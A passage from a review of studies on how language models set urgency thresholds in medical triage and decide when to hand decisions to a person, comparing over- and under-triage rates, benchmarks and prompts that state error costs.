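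Rewritten cases are worth having a person check. In the replication, a physician compared 60 patient-voice rewrites with the originals and found that eight had changed the urgency or content, for instance by softening a warning sign. The researchers replaced those eight. A drop in accuracy also doesn't establish whether a threshold moved. Rewording often made the models recommend more unnecessary care, which suggests lower thresholds. But in several conditions DeepSeek-R1-32B both recommended unnecessary care and missed care that was needed, which looks more like poorer ranking of cases. Running a whole ladder of cases in each wording would distinguish a shifted threshold from poorer ranking.

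### Letting the patient answer

In response to the original study, an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is built for exchanges in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The company also said that only a limited number of users had access while it worked on safety. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026), the spokesperson added that follow-up questions can change the assessment of risk.

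The replication gives this objection some support. In 37 percent of free-text answers, the models asked the patient at least one question, which the original prompt had forbidden. The six models also sent the ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department every time when the message included the laboratory results, but at most half the time when it listed only symptoms in the patient's voice. The missing readings seem to have caused the lower rate. ChatGPT Health, however, under-triaged the same patient in 5 of 16 answers with the results and in none without them, so more information would not necessarily have helped.

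A longer conversation does not guarantee better triage either. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) stopped recorded conversations between nurses and patients at five points and asked models for a triage level at each. The models did not perform better when given what the patient said after the opening complaint.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted answers the most important experiment still missing from this research, including their own. The evaluator writes the patient's replies in advance, so every model gets the same facts when it asks for them, without the variation that a language model playing the patient would introduce. For the ketoacidosis case, one script could give the original glucose reading of 320 and raised ketones, a second could give normal readings, and in a third the patient could have no meter. A model with a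 sensible threshold should give different final advice for the first two scripts. If its first answer said to go in when readings were impossible to get, it should also send the third patient in. The evaluator should score the first reply as well as the final one, since some patients will never write back.

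## Urgency thresholds across models in medical triage

Wording and format can change a model's threshold, so a fair comparison between models needs the same cases in the same format. AcuityBench provides such a comparison for twelve models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, which resolved borderline cases very differently.

### Twelve models on the same cases

Linzmayer and colleagues combined five public collections into a benchmark. It contains 369 health conversations from the HealthBench test set, 362 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions, 60 synthetic messages to clinics, and 123 written cases, 78 of them from the ChatGPT Health study. For 247 cases, the original labels already fitted the benchmark's four levels of urgency. Twenty emergency physicians rated the other 667, with five physicians per case, and could endorse two adjacent levels.

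A rule then separated consensus cases from ambiguous ones by how much the physicians disagreed. The disagreement between two physicians was the squared number of levels between their ratings, or zero if the ratings shared a level. A case counted as ambiguous if the average over all pairs of physicians exceeded 0.75. This produced 697 consensus cases and 217 ambiguous ones.

The rule can classify a case as consensus even when the five physicians split three to two. Suppose three choose a visit within 24 to 48 hours and two choose the emergency department. Six of the ten pairs differ by one level, so the average is 0.6 and the case counts as consensus, with the majority's level as the only right answer. If four physicians agree and the fifth is two levels away, the average is 1.6 and the case is ambiguous. Some of a model's errors on the consensus cases may therefore be choices that two of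 the five emergency physicians also made. Such cases are probably a minority, because agreement within the consensus group was high overall.

Except for the last column, the table covers the 527 consensus cases with a single right answer. The last column shows, for the 170 borderline cases, the share of acceptable answers that were the more urgent of the two levels. All figures are for forced choice unless labeled free text.

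| Model | Accuracy | Over-triage | Under-triage | Over-triage, free text | Under-triage, free text | More urgent level, borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 3.6% | 28.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% | 55.8% |
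| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 8.4% | 14.8% | 2.7% | 26.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.1% | 18.2% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 19.9% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 72.9% | 16.5% | 10.6% | 7.8% | 15.4% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 25.1% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 14.0% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0% | 28.8% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 25.2% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 13.9% | 27.7% | 4.7% | 30.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.2% | 26.8% | 17.1% | 2.3% | 30.9% | 35.9% |
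| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 31.3% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 35.7% | 42.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini are almost equally accurate, but most of Gemini's errors rate cases as too urgent, while most of GPT-5-mini's rate them as not urgent enough. Gemini recognised 260 of the 262 emergencies. Among the five models with accuracies between 76 and 80 percent, the share of errors that overstate urgency ranges from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths. As with the psychiatric chatbots, this suggests that the models differ more in their thresholds than in their ability to rank cases.

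The borderline cases support that reading, because neither level in a pair is an error and a model's choice between them mainly reflects its threshold. Gemini chose the more urgent level most often, and GPT-5-mini was among the models that chose it least. Gemini also answered above the pair more often than below it (11.2 percent of cases versus 3.5 percent), while GPT-5-mini more often answered below it (10.6 percent versus 2.4 percent). But 91 of the 170 cases lie between a visit within 24 to 48 hours and the emergency department, so the last column mostly describes the threshold for emergency care.

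Claude Opus 4.7 made fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-5.4. A general shift towards more or less urgency can't explain that, so Claude Opus 4.7 probably ranks these cases by urgency more accurately. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B made many errors of both kinds because they assigned most cases, serious or mild, to the 24-to-48-hour category. They could have a low threshold for seeing a doctor soon and a high one for emergency care, or they could be poor at ranking cases. Overall error rates can't distinguish these explanations.

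### The shift in free text

GPT-4.1, acting as judge, assigned an urgency level to each model's free-text answers. When that level differed from the model's forced choice, it was lower 91 percent of the time, averaged across models. All twelve models over-triaged less and under-triaged more in free text than in forced choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's under-triage rate rose from 2.5 percent in forced choice to 16.5 percent in free text, a difference as large as the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini in forced choice.

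In emergencies, answers often began with a softer recommendation, such as calling a doctor, and only later listed the reasons for going to the emergency department. The softer advice was often right for mild cases, and accuracy on those cases improved. The judge probably didn't cause the shift, since in the audit of 132 answers its ratings averaged 0.09 and 0.01 levels higher than those of the two people who checked them.

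The shift towards less urgency changed the models' accuracy ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which over-triaged a quarter of cases in forced choice, rose from eighth place to first. Claude Opus 4.7 had over-triaged and under-triaged about equally often, so the shift mostly added under-triage, and it fell from first place to sixth. A model's accuracy ranking in one format can therefore depend on whether its thresholds were too low to begin with.

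### Cases on which physicians disagree

On the 217 ambiguous cases, no model's answers matched the spread of the physicians' ratings. Linzmayer and colleagues sampled each model five times per case and measured how far its answers would have to move, on average, to reproduce that spread. This distance was between 0.82 and 0.96 levels. Much of it arises because each model tends to give the same answer each time it sees a case. If physicians divide evenly among three neighbouring levels and a model always picks the middle one, the distance is already 0.67. A single physician asked five times would presumably also give more uniform answers than the group.

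Pooling answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the distance to 0.74. More than half of the pooled answers still fell on a single level in 91.2 percent of the ambiguous cases, while the physicians' ratings were similarly concentrated in 8.3 percent. On average, the pooled answers were 0.32 levels more urgent than the physicians' ratings. All the physicians worked in emergency medicine, and Linzmayer and colleagues note that clinicians from other specialties might set different thresholds, especially for milder cases.

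In another test, a model replaced one physician on each five-member panel. This changed the panel's median rating in 32 to 39 percent of substitutions, depending on the model. Substituting a sixth physician would also have changed some medians, but each case had only five physician ratings, so the models' effect can't be compared with that of another physician. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 changed the median equally often even though they triage very differently, which suggests that the figure depends more on how much the physicians on each panel disagreed than on the model.

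GPT-5.4 also acted as an adjudicator. After seeing the physicians' ratings, it changed its answer in 70 of the 217 cases, 39 times towards less urgency and 31 times towards more. To test whether the ratings were influencing it, the researchers took 20 cases that the physicians had unanimously rated as emergencies and attached made-up ratings that disagreed with each other. GPT-5.4 called 14 of the 20 cases emergencies. It might have missed some of the other six anyway, but in several of them its reasoning moved towards the less urgent ratings. A hospital that shows a model physicians' opinions may therefore change the model's urgency threshold as well as give it information about the case.

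### Real patients in Thessaloniki and Istanbul

The records of a busy emergency department may lack important facts that written cases usually contain. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. The reference answer was the Emergency Severity Index level an emergency physician assigned when the patient arrived. The models received each patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness where the physician had recorded them.

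On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, by between 0.15 levels (GPT-5 Instant) and 0.74 levels (Grok 4). Nedos and colleagues do not report separate over-triage and under-triage rates, but these averages allow a rough estimate. If every error were exactly one level, the two rates would add up to the share of disagreements and differ by the average error. DeepSeek V3.1 disagreed with the physicians on 40.6 percent of patients and was 0.22 levels too urgent on average, which gives about 31 percent over-triage and 9 percent under-triage. The same calculation gives 47 and 9 percent for Gemini 2.5, 49 and 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, and 37 and 22 percent for GPT-5 Instant. Errors of two or more levels would change these figures.

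Claude's errors nearly all went in one direction, so thresholds explain many of them, and reading its labels as less urgent might correct them. GPT-5 Instant's errors went both ways and partly cancelled out, which gave it the smallest average error of the seven models, but it probably ranked the cases least accurately. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, counts large disagreements more heavily, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5 Instant's was only 0.18, compared with 0.40 for Claude and 0.47 for DeepSeek.

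DeepSeek's lead is less certain because the researchers excluded 9.6 percent of its answers as unusable, the highest share of any model. The paper also reports Claude's accuracy inconsistently, as 61.7 percent in the abstract and 48.0 percent in the results, where DeepSeek's is 59.4 percent. The abstract gives the two models the same kappa.

The models also gave a yes-or-no answer on whether each patient needed hospital admission, so *d′* and *c* apply. Both measures also apply to the Istanbul study of children, in which Aygun and colleagues tested ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 alongside the nurses, using a paediatric specialist's ratings as the reference. Critical patients in that study were those the specialist rated level 2, since none of the 1,505 children was at level 1.

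| Decision | Decision-maker | Caught | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical child, Istanbul | Nurses | 37.2% | 0.1% | 2.9 | +1.8 |
| | ChatGPT 4o | 82.9% | 2.0% | 3.0 | +0.6 |
| | Grok 3 | 97.7% | 15.5% | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Admission, Thessaloniki | Claude Sonnet 4 | about 75% | about 24% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen 3 | about 79% | about 43% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| | GPT-5 Instant | under 25% | about 15% | under 0.4 | over +0.8 |

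In Istanbul, the two models were about equally good at telling critical children from the others and differed almost entirely in their thresholds. The same may be true of the nurses, although their *d′* is based on a single false alarm, and two more would have lowered it to about 2.5. In Thessaloniki, the models differed in both ability and threshold. Qwen had a lower threshold for admission than Claude and also ranked patients less well. GPT-5 Instant could hardly distinguish patients who needed admission from those who didn't. It also rated patients as slightly too urgent but recommended admission for very few of them, so its low threshold for urgency did not carry over to admission.

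In the Istanbul counts, Grok 3 found 19 more critical children than ChatGPT 4o but raised 186 more false alarms, or about ten for each additional child. A hospital that considers a missed critical child more than ten times as bad as a false alarm should prefer Grok's threshold for this decision, even though Grok's overall accuracy was lower, at 47.0 percent against ChatGPT's 76.1 percent.

Across all urgency levels, Aygun and colleagues report that ChatGPT 4o over-triaged 9.1 percent of the children and under-triaged 14.8 percent, while Grok 3 over-triaged 36.3 percent and under-triaged 16.6 percent. If Grok had only applied a lower threshold at every level, it would have under-triaged fewer children than ChatGPT, so it must differ in some other way at the less urgent levels. These overall rates are less reliable than the rates for critical children. For the nurses, the paper's summary gives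 12.4 percent over-triage and 34.5 percent under-triage, but its cross-tabulation of the same children gives 19.6 and 27.3 percent. The cross-tabulation is probably right, because its columns match the specialists' totals. It still shows the nurses under-triaging more often than they over-triaged, but by a smaller margin than in the summary.

The specialists could see how the children looked and behaved, while the models received only a short list of complaints, chronic illnesses and vital signs. The researchers excluded children who came by ambulance or with injuries, so the results provide little evidence about the most obvious emergencies.

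### Sixteen models and a German triage desk

Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested the largest number of models in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, using the records of 16,107 adults who walked into a German university emergency department. They compared the models' triage levels with those specialised nurses had assigned, and weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. A model reached 0.75 only when the prompt led it through the triage procedure step by step. That figure is close to the agreement reported between human raters. They conclude that this kind of prompting matters more than a model's size or design.

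The nurses also decided whether each patient belonged in the emergency department or in an urgent care practice, and no model's kappa on this decision exceeded 0.30. Poor judgement can produce a kappa about this low, and so can a different threshold. Suppose nurses send 30 percent of patients to the emergency department, and a model that ranks patients in exactly the same order sends 70 percent. They agree on 60 percent of patients, chance alone would produce agreement on 42 percent, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.31. Studies therefore need to report the share of patients that each side sends, because kappa alone doesn't show whether to change the threshold or the model.

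When the researchers repeated the question, the answers varied substantially in 23 percent of cases, as one would expect for patients near a model's threshold. The nurses supplied the reference answers, so if they tended to miss critical patients, a model with the same tendency could still have a high kappa.

### Newer models in respiratory medicine and urology

Two studies of written questions tested models from 2026. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked the consumer versions of three chatbots 150 questions in July about breathing and lung disease. A third of the questions described emergencies, a third described problems that needed a doctor within three days, and a third described problems that needed routine care or none. A panel of five clinicians set the reference answers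 and accepted a range of urgency levels where more than one was reasonable.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-triage | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Under-triage | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Same clinical advice when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The gap between Grok 4.1 and ChatGPT-5.5 looks more like a difference in ability than in threshold. Higher thresholds alone should have made Grok over-triage less, but it over-triaged slightly more. It also recognised all the essential warning signs in fewer of the high-risk questions (68 percent, against 88 percent for ChatGPT). The scoring would also have hidden many differences in threshold, because it counted any answer within the acceptable range as correct.

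The high-risk rates may be slightly too low. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable advice on 42 of these 50 questions and under-triaged 4, which leaves 4 without a result. These 4 can't be over-triage, since the questions were already at the highest level. Unclear advice can explain at most 2 of them, since only 2 of the chatbot's 150 answers lacked a clear recommendation. The counts for the other two chatbots have similar gaps.

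*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 50 cases in Chinese, half of them emergencies, and submitted each case to each model three times. Two urologists set the reference answers on a three-level scale, and a third expert resolved disagreements. DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.8-MAX correctly distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies in every answer. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 93.3 percent of emergencies and raised no false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised every emergency but sent 4 percent of non-emergencies to the emergency department.

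Claude may have a slightly higher threshold than GPT-5.6, but the difference comes from five missed emergencies and three false alarms in 150 answers from each model. When nearly every answer is right, there are too few cases near the threshold to locate it. The models differed much more on milder cases, recognising between 51.5 and 87.9 percent of those for which staying at home was appropriate. Claude gave the same urgency level in all three runs for only 78 percent of cases, compared with 96 percent for the most consistent model, a Chinese health assistant called Ant Afu. The cases where Claude was inconsistent would be a good place to look for its thresholds.

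### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These studies are hard to combine into one over-triage rate and one under-triage rate per model because they differ in design as well as in the models tested. Cai and colleagues compare their overall accuracy of 89.1 percent with 47.5, 61.7 and 76.6 percent in earlier studies. They note that the difference may be due to newer models, but it may also be due to their three-level scale, narrow range of conditions and complete case descriptions.

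| Study | Cases | Scale | Source of reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linzmayer and colleagues | 914 messages and written cases | Four levels, by when and where to seek care | Existing labels or five emergency physicians |
| Nedos and colleagues | 39,375 patients | Emergency Severity Index, five levels | Physician on arrival |
| Benning and colleagues | 16,107 adults | Emergency Severity Index | Triage nurses |
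| Aygun and colleagues | 1,505 children | Emergency Severity Index | Paediatric specialist |
| Xiao and colleagues | 150 questions | Five levels, by when and where to seek care | Panel of five clinicians, with acceptable ranges |
| Cai and colleagues | 50 written cases | Emergency, outpatient visit or home | Two urologists |

The scales measure different things. An Emergency Severity Index level depends partly on how many tests and treatments a patient is likely to need, so a model can choose too urgent a level because it overestimates how many tests the hospital would do. The respiratory scale has a same-day level, which AcuityBench lacks, so advice to see a doctor today doesn't have to be rounded to a more or less urgent level.

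A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whose ratings serve as the reference. ChatGPT 4o flagged 134 of the Istanbul children as critical, and the specialists agreed on 107 of them, or 80 percent. The nurses rated only 49 children as critical. If their ratings had been the reference, at most 49 of ChatGPT's 134 flags could have been correct, and most would have counted as false alarms.

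A model's scores depend just as much on the case mix. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified about 99 percent of the emergencies in AcuityBench and about 60 percent of the other cases. Emergencies make up half of the benchmark. In a service where they made up a tenth and the rest of the mix stayed the same, the model's accuracy would fall from 79 to about 64 percent and its over-triage rate would rise from 18 to about 33 percent, even if its thresholds stayed the same. The ranking of models can also change. When Linzmayer and colleagues left out the Reddit posts, which contain many mild cases, GPT-5-mini fell from third place to eighth.

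Overall accuracy does not show how often a model errs at each level of urgency. As Cai and colleagues note, a program that answered "emergency" to everything would be 50 percent accurate on their cases and miss no emergency, but it would send all 25 of the other patients to the emergency department. On AcuityBench it would also score 50 percent, less than four points below Llama 3.3 70B. Among the Istanbul children, a program that put everyone at level 2 would score 8.6 percent. A study should therefore report errors separately for each level of the reference answer, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did for psychiatric cases.

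Even a finding such as "Grok is cautious" doesn't hold across studies. Grok 3 had the lower threshold for critical illness in the Istanbul study, and Grok 4 gave the most urgent ratings in the Thessaloniki study, but Grok 4.1 under-triaged more than its two competitors on the respiratory questions. The studies used different versions of Grok and different patients. The response format also differed. In the first two studies, the models chose a level on a scale, while the respiratory study scored free-text advice, the format in which all twelve models in AcuityBench conveyed less urgency.

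## When models hand a decision to a person, and how stated costs change that

The triage tests made models choose a level of urgency even for borderline cases. In many deployments, a model can also pass the case to a person. Loan software can leave an application for an officer, and a coding agent can stop and ask before it deletes a file. The implicit threshold here is the lowest probability of being right at which the model acts without asking.

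### The escalation rule

Let *p* be the probability that the model's decision is right. Asking a person costs C_ask, in time and delay, whether or not the model was right. Acting on a wrong decision costs C_error, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_error. Asking is the cheaper choice when

C_ask < (1 − *p*) × C_error,

which rearranges to

*p* < 1 − C_ask / C_error.

If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent, and if it costs 20 times as much, the threshold is 95 percent. If an error costs only twice as much, the threshold is 50 percent, so a model that picks the likelier of two answers should never ask, because it is right at least half the time.

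This version of the cost rule treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in triage. Suppose a miss costs 19, a false alarm costs 1, and calling a nurse who is always right costs 0.5. The man with the sore calf has a 10 percent probability of an emergency, so sending him in has an expected cost of 0.9 and keeping him at home has an expected cost of 1.9. Calling the nurse is therefore the best choice. With these costs, calling has the lowest expected cost whenever the probability of an emergency is between 2.6 and 50 percent.

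The person may also be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives the rule for a junior software agent that can call on a more reliable senior one. If the senior is right with probability *q*, the threshold falls to *q* − C_ask / C_error. For example, if the senior is right 90 percent of the time and an error costs four times as much as asking, the junior should ask only when its own chance of being right is below 65 percent. The threshold rises again if the junior has many steps left, because handing over saves the cost of those steps.

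The rule also needs an accurate estimate of *p*. Suppose a model hands over whenever its estimate is below 75 percent, but its estimates are always 10 points too high. It then hands over only when the true probability is below 65 percent. At a true probability of 70 percent it acts, and the expected cost is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times the cost of asking. If its estimates are instead 10 points too low, it hands over every decision with a true probability below 85 percent, including those between 75 and 85 percent, where acting has the lower expected cost.

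A bias of *μ* moves the effective threshold from *τ* to *τ* − *μ*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. Someone who sees only which decisions a model hands over can't tell an overconfident model with a threshold of 75 percent from a well-calibrated one with a threshold of 65 percent.

### Eight models and a stated accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to separate the two by supplying the accuracy themselves. In their four main datasets of human decisions, a model had to predict whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each case came with the record of a simple statistical rule, for example that the lender approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700.

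The test had two turns. In the first, the model gave its reasoning in one sentence and made a prediction. In the second, it saw that prediction and chose to implement it or pass the decision to a person. The researchers sampled 250 scenarios for each condition and fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates. The crossing point is the accuracy at which that line reaches 50 percent. The last column of the table gives the corresponding cost ratio, 1 / (1 − crossing point).

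| Model | Crossing point | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A model usually escalates when the accuracy is below its crossing point, so a higher crossing point means more escalation. The paper's results section states this correctly, but its introduction reverses it, linking a preference for escalating to a lower threshold.

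At an accuracy of 80 percent, GPT-5-mini would usually act and GPT-5-nano would usually hand the decision to a person, although both come from the same company and generation. Their crossing points are 38 points apart. Size doesn't predict the direction of the difference, since the larger Qwen model hands decisions over much more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini does so much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Eight models are too few to rule out a weak relationship with size. Still, an operator who replaces one of these models with another from the same family can't assume that the threshold will stay the same.

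The differences are too large to be an artefact of the fitting, but the individual numbers are rough because one line covers all the datasets. If a model switches at 65 percent for hotel bookings and at 85 percent for toxic comments, the pooled line may cross near 75 percent, which is wrong for both tasks. The fifth dataset, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju report separately, suggests that this happens. It concerns which people an autonomous car should save in an unavoidable accident. Qwen3.5-9B predicted people's choices with 61.2 percent accuracy, above its pooled crossing point of 56 percent, yet it handed 68.3 percent of these decisions to a person. Supplying an accuracy figure made little difference to most models on this dataset, although Llama 4 Maverick handed over 84.0 percent of decisions with one and 94.6 percent without.

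Pooling also complicates the comparison between the two GPT-5 models. A content filter kept GPT-5-mini from running on the film ratings, so its line is based on three datasets and GPT-5-nano's on four. Some of the 38 points may be due to the film ratings.

A straight line summarizes the results poorly because several models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose. The lowest crossing points are doubtful, as are the two over 100 percent, which are impossible. A rule that always predicts the more common of two outcomes is right at least half the time, so 53 percent is almost at the bottom of the scale. It is safer to say that GPT-5-mini usually acts at nearly any accuracy than that it switches at 53 percent. Logistic curves with a separate crossing point for each dataset would show how much a model's threshold depends on the task.

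The cost ratios also assume that the stated figure is the model's probability of being right. If the lender approved 91 percent of similar applicants and the model predicts a rejection, the figure implies that the model has a 9 percent chance of being right. It is then sensible for the model to hand the decision to a person, but on the chart it appears to be handing over a decision it would probably get right.

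### Working out what a model believes about its own accuracy

Outside an experiment, nobody tells the model how accurate it is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju therefore ran the same cases without the accuracy figure and interpreted the results by comparing them with those from the runs that included it. For example, if a model hands 30 percent of loan decisions to a person when it gets no figure, and does the same when the stated accuracy is 85 percent, they would infer that it acts as if it were right 85 percent of the time.

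By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The average inferred belief ranged from 76 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 97 percent for Mixtral 8x7B, while the models' average accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent. Beliefs and thresholds were largely unrelated. For example, Mixtral appeared the most overconfident but had one of the two highest crossing points.

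GPT-5-mini's inferred belief was far from its actual accuracy in some conditions, but the errors cancelled out in the average, which was 80 percent against an actual accuracy of 78 percent. The inferred belief was 38 points too low in one condition on loans and 27 points too high in one on Wikipedia comments. A single correction to the threshold would not fix both errors, because the model hands over decisions too often on some loans and too rarely on some comments.

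The inference assumes that the accuracy figure changes only the model's belief. But telling a model that accuracy is 85 percent also draws attention to the 15 percent of errors. Without that information, a model may escalate less often only because nothing in the prompt raises the possibility of a mistake. It would then look overconfident even if its belief were not inflated. The method is also imprecise where escalation hardly depends on accuracy. If the escalation rate falls by 20 points while accuracy rises by 35, an error of 5 points in the measured rate shifts the inferred belief by almost 9 points. Asking the models directly for a probability would be a useful check on both problems.

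### Telling the model what errors cost

Early attempts to change a model's priorities used examples of good decisions. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced which patient a doctor should see first in each of 200 pairs. Agreement with Kohane's own choices as a physician was low, with a kappa between 0.17 and 0.23 overall and at most 0.11 on the pairs marked as hard. Kohane then put 100 other decisions into the prompt as a guide and scored each model by the change in its agreement plus the change in its consistency between runs.

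The examples helped some models and made others worse. Slightly changing the target, to give priority to patients with eye pain, changed the models' ranking. The model has to infer the priorities behind such examples. The score also has a weakness, because it would count a model as more compliant if it became more consistent without agreeing any better.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju took a more direct approach and added a sentence to tell the models that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They counted how often two of the models chose correctly, which at this ratio means escalating when accuracy is below 75 percent and acting when it is above. They also varied how much the models could reason before answering.

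| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only when it was given both the sentence stating the costs and added reasoning. With reasoning alone, it predicted more accurately but escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out. GPT-5-mini gained 11 points from the cost sentence alone, possibly because OpenAI doesn't let users switch that model's reasoning off entirely. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which generalises from Qwen's result to claim that stating costs has no effect on its own. The runs with added reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition, so their results are less precise than the others.

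Counting correct choices also gives trivial and serious mistakes equal weight. At 76 percent accuracy, asking costs 1 and acting costs 0.96 on average, so the wrong choice adds only 0.04. At 50 percent, acting costs 2 on average, so the wrong choice adds 1. Two models with the same score could therefore make mistakes with very different costs. Reporting the average cost per decision would show this difference.

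In emergency triage, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues varied the stated costs much more widely. For each of 1,248 versions of the ChatGPT Health cases, they first asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and then, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They calculated the cost ratio that best explained the recommendations, given the model's own probabilities. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes the general method, which needs no reference answers, so every case, including borderline ones, adds information about the model's priorities.

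When no costs were stated, the models' recommendations gave moderate to strong priority to avoiding missed emergencies. The strength of that priority varied between models and between reasoning settings of one model, so an operator who changes only the reasoning setting may accidentally move the threshold.

When the prompt stated a cost ratio, GPT and DeepSeek models that could reason before answering followed it closely over most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning barely responded to changes in the ratio, however large. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction, but too little, especially when the prompt made a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm or a tenth as bad. Giving the models the equivalent probability threshold instead produced similar results, so the arithmetic is probably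 not the main obstacle. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly summarizes the earlier work on revealed preferences as showing that models tend to fall back on their own preferences.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues use these results to reinterpret ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies. The service had referred about half of the emergencies and about 10 percent of the other cases. Yet GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind it, ranks the cases well. The models they tested gave a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency between 95 and 99 percent of the time. When the prompt described a miss as five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, GPT-5-mini referred roughly 50 percent more emergencies, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They conclude that an unstated preference against over-referral explains much of the under-triage.

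The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a lower threshold alone should also have sent in more of the other patients. The service also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms, and Yamin, Kelly and colleagues suggest that it may not have applied one cost ratio consistently. They couldn't reproduce the service's instructions or safeguards, and the only emergencies are still the original four cases.

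In an expanded comparison with 640 emergencies, the same prompts raised the share sent to the emergency department by about 30 percent, with slightly more unnecessary referrals. But physicians were torn between the emergency department and a visit within 24 to 48 hours in 448 of those cases. Counting them all as emergencies builds a low threshold into the reference answers.

### When a stated threshold changes nothing

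Small open models can appear to follow stated costs without doing so. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested twelve versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. The prompt gave a threshold *t* and the scores: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and *t* for an abstention. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 − *t* and a wrong answer loses 1, so the escalation rule gives a threshold of *t*. The cost ratio is 2 when *t* is 0.5 and 10 when *t* is 0.9.

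At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised that to 91 percent. This increase doesn't show that the models had become suitably careful. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it reduced it by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it. The models sometimes contradicted themselves by declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a stricter one. In the worst version, this affected 40 percent of questions.

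The wording of the rule affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold fixed at 0.75, the abstention rate was 24 percent when the prompt expressed the rule as penalty points, and 35 and 10 percent with two paraphrases. When the prompt simply permitted abstention and gave no threshold, the rate was 55 percent.

A model that can apply a threshold to a supplied probability may not apply it to its own answers. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, two larger models in the same paper, did respond to the threshold when the prompt gave them the probability that an answer was right. When they had to judge that probability themselves, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rate by about 3 points. An operator who states costs in a prompt should therefore run the same cases through the final prompt with at least two different cost ratios and check that the handover rate changes.

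### Training a model to apply the costs

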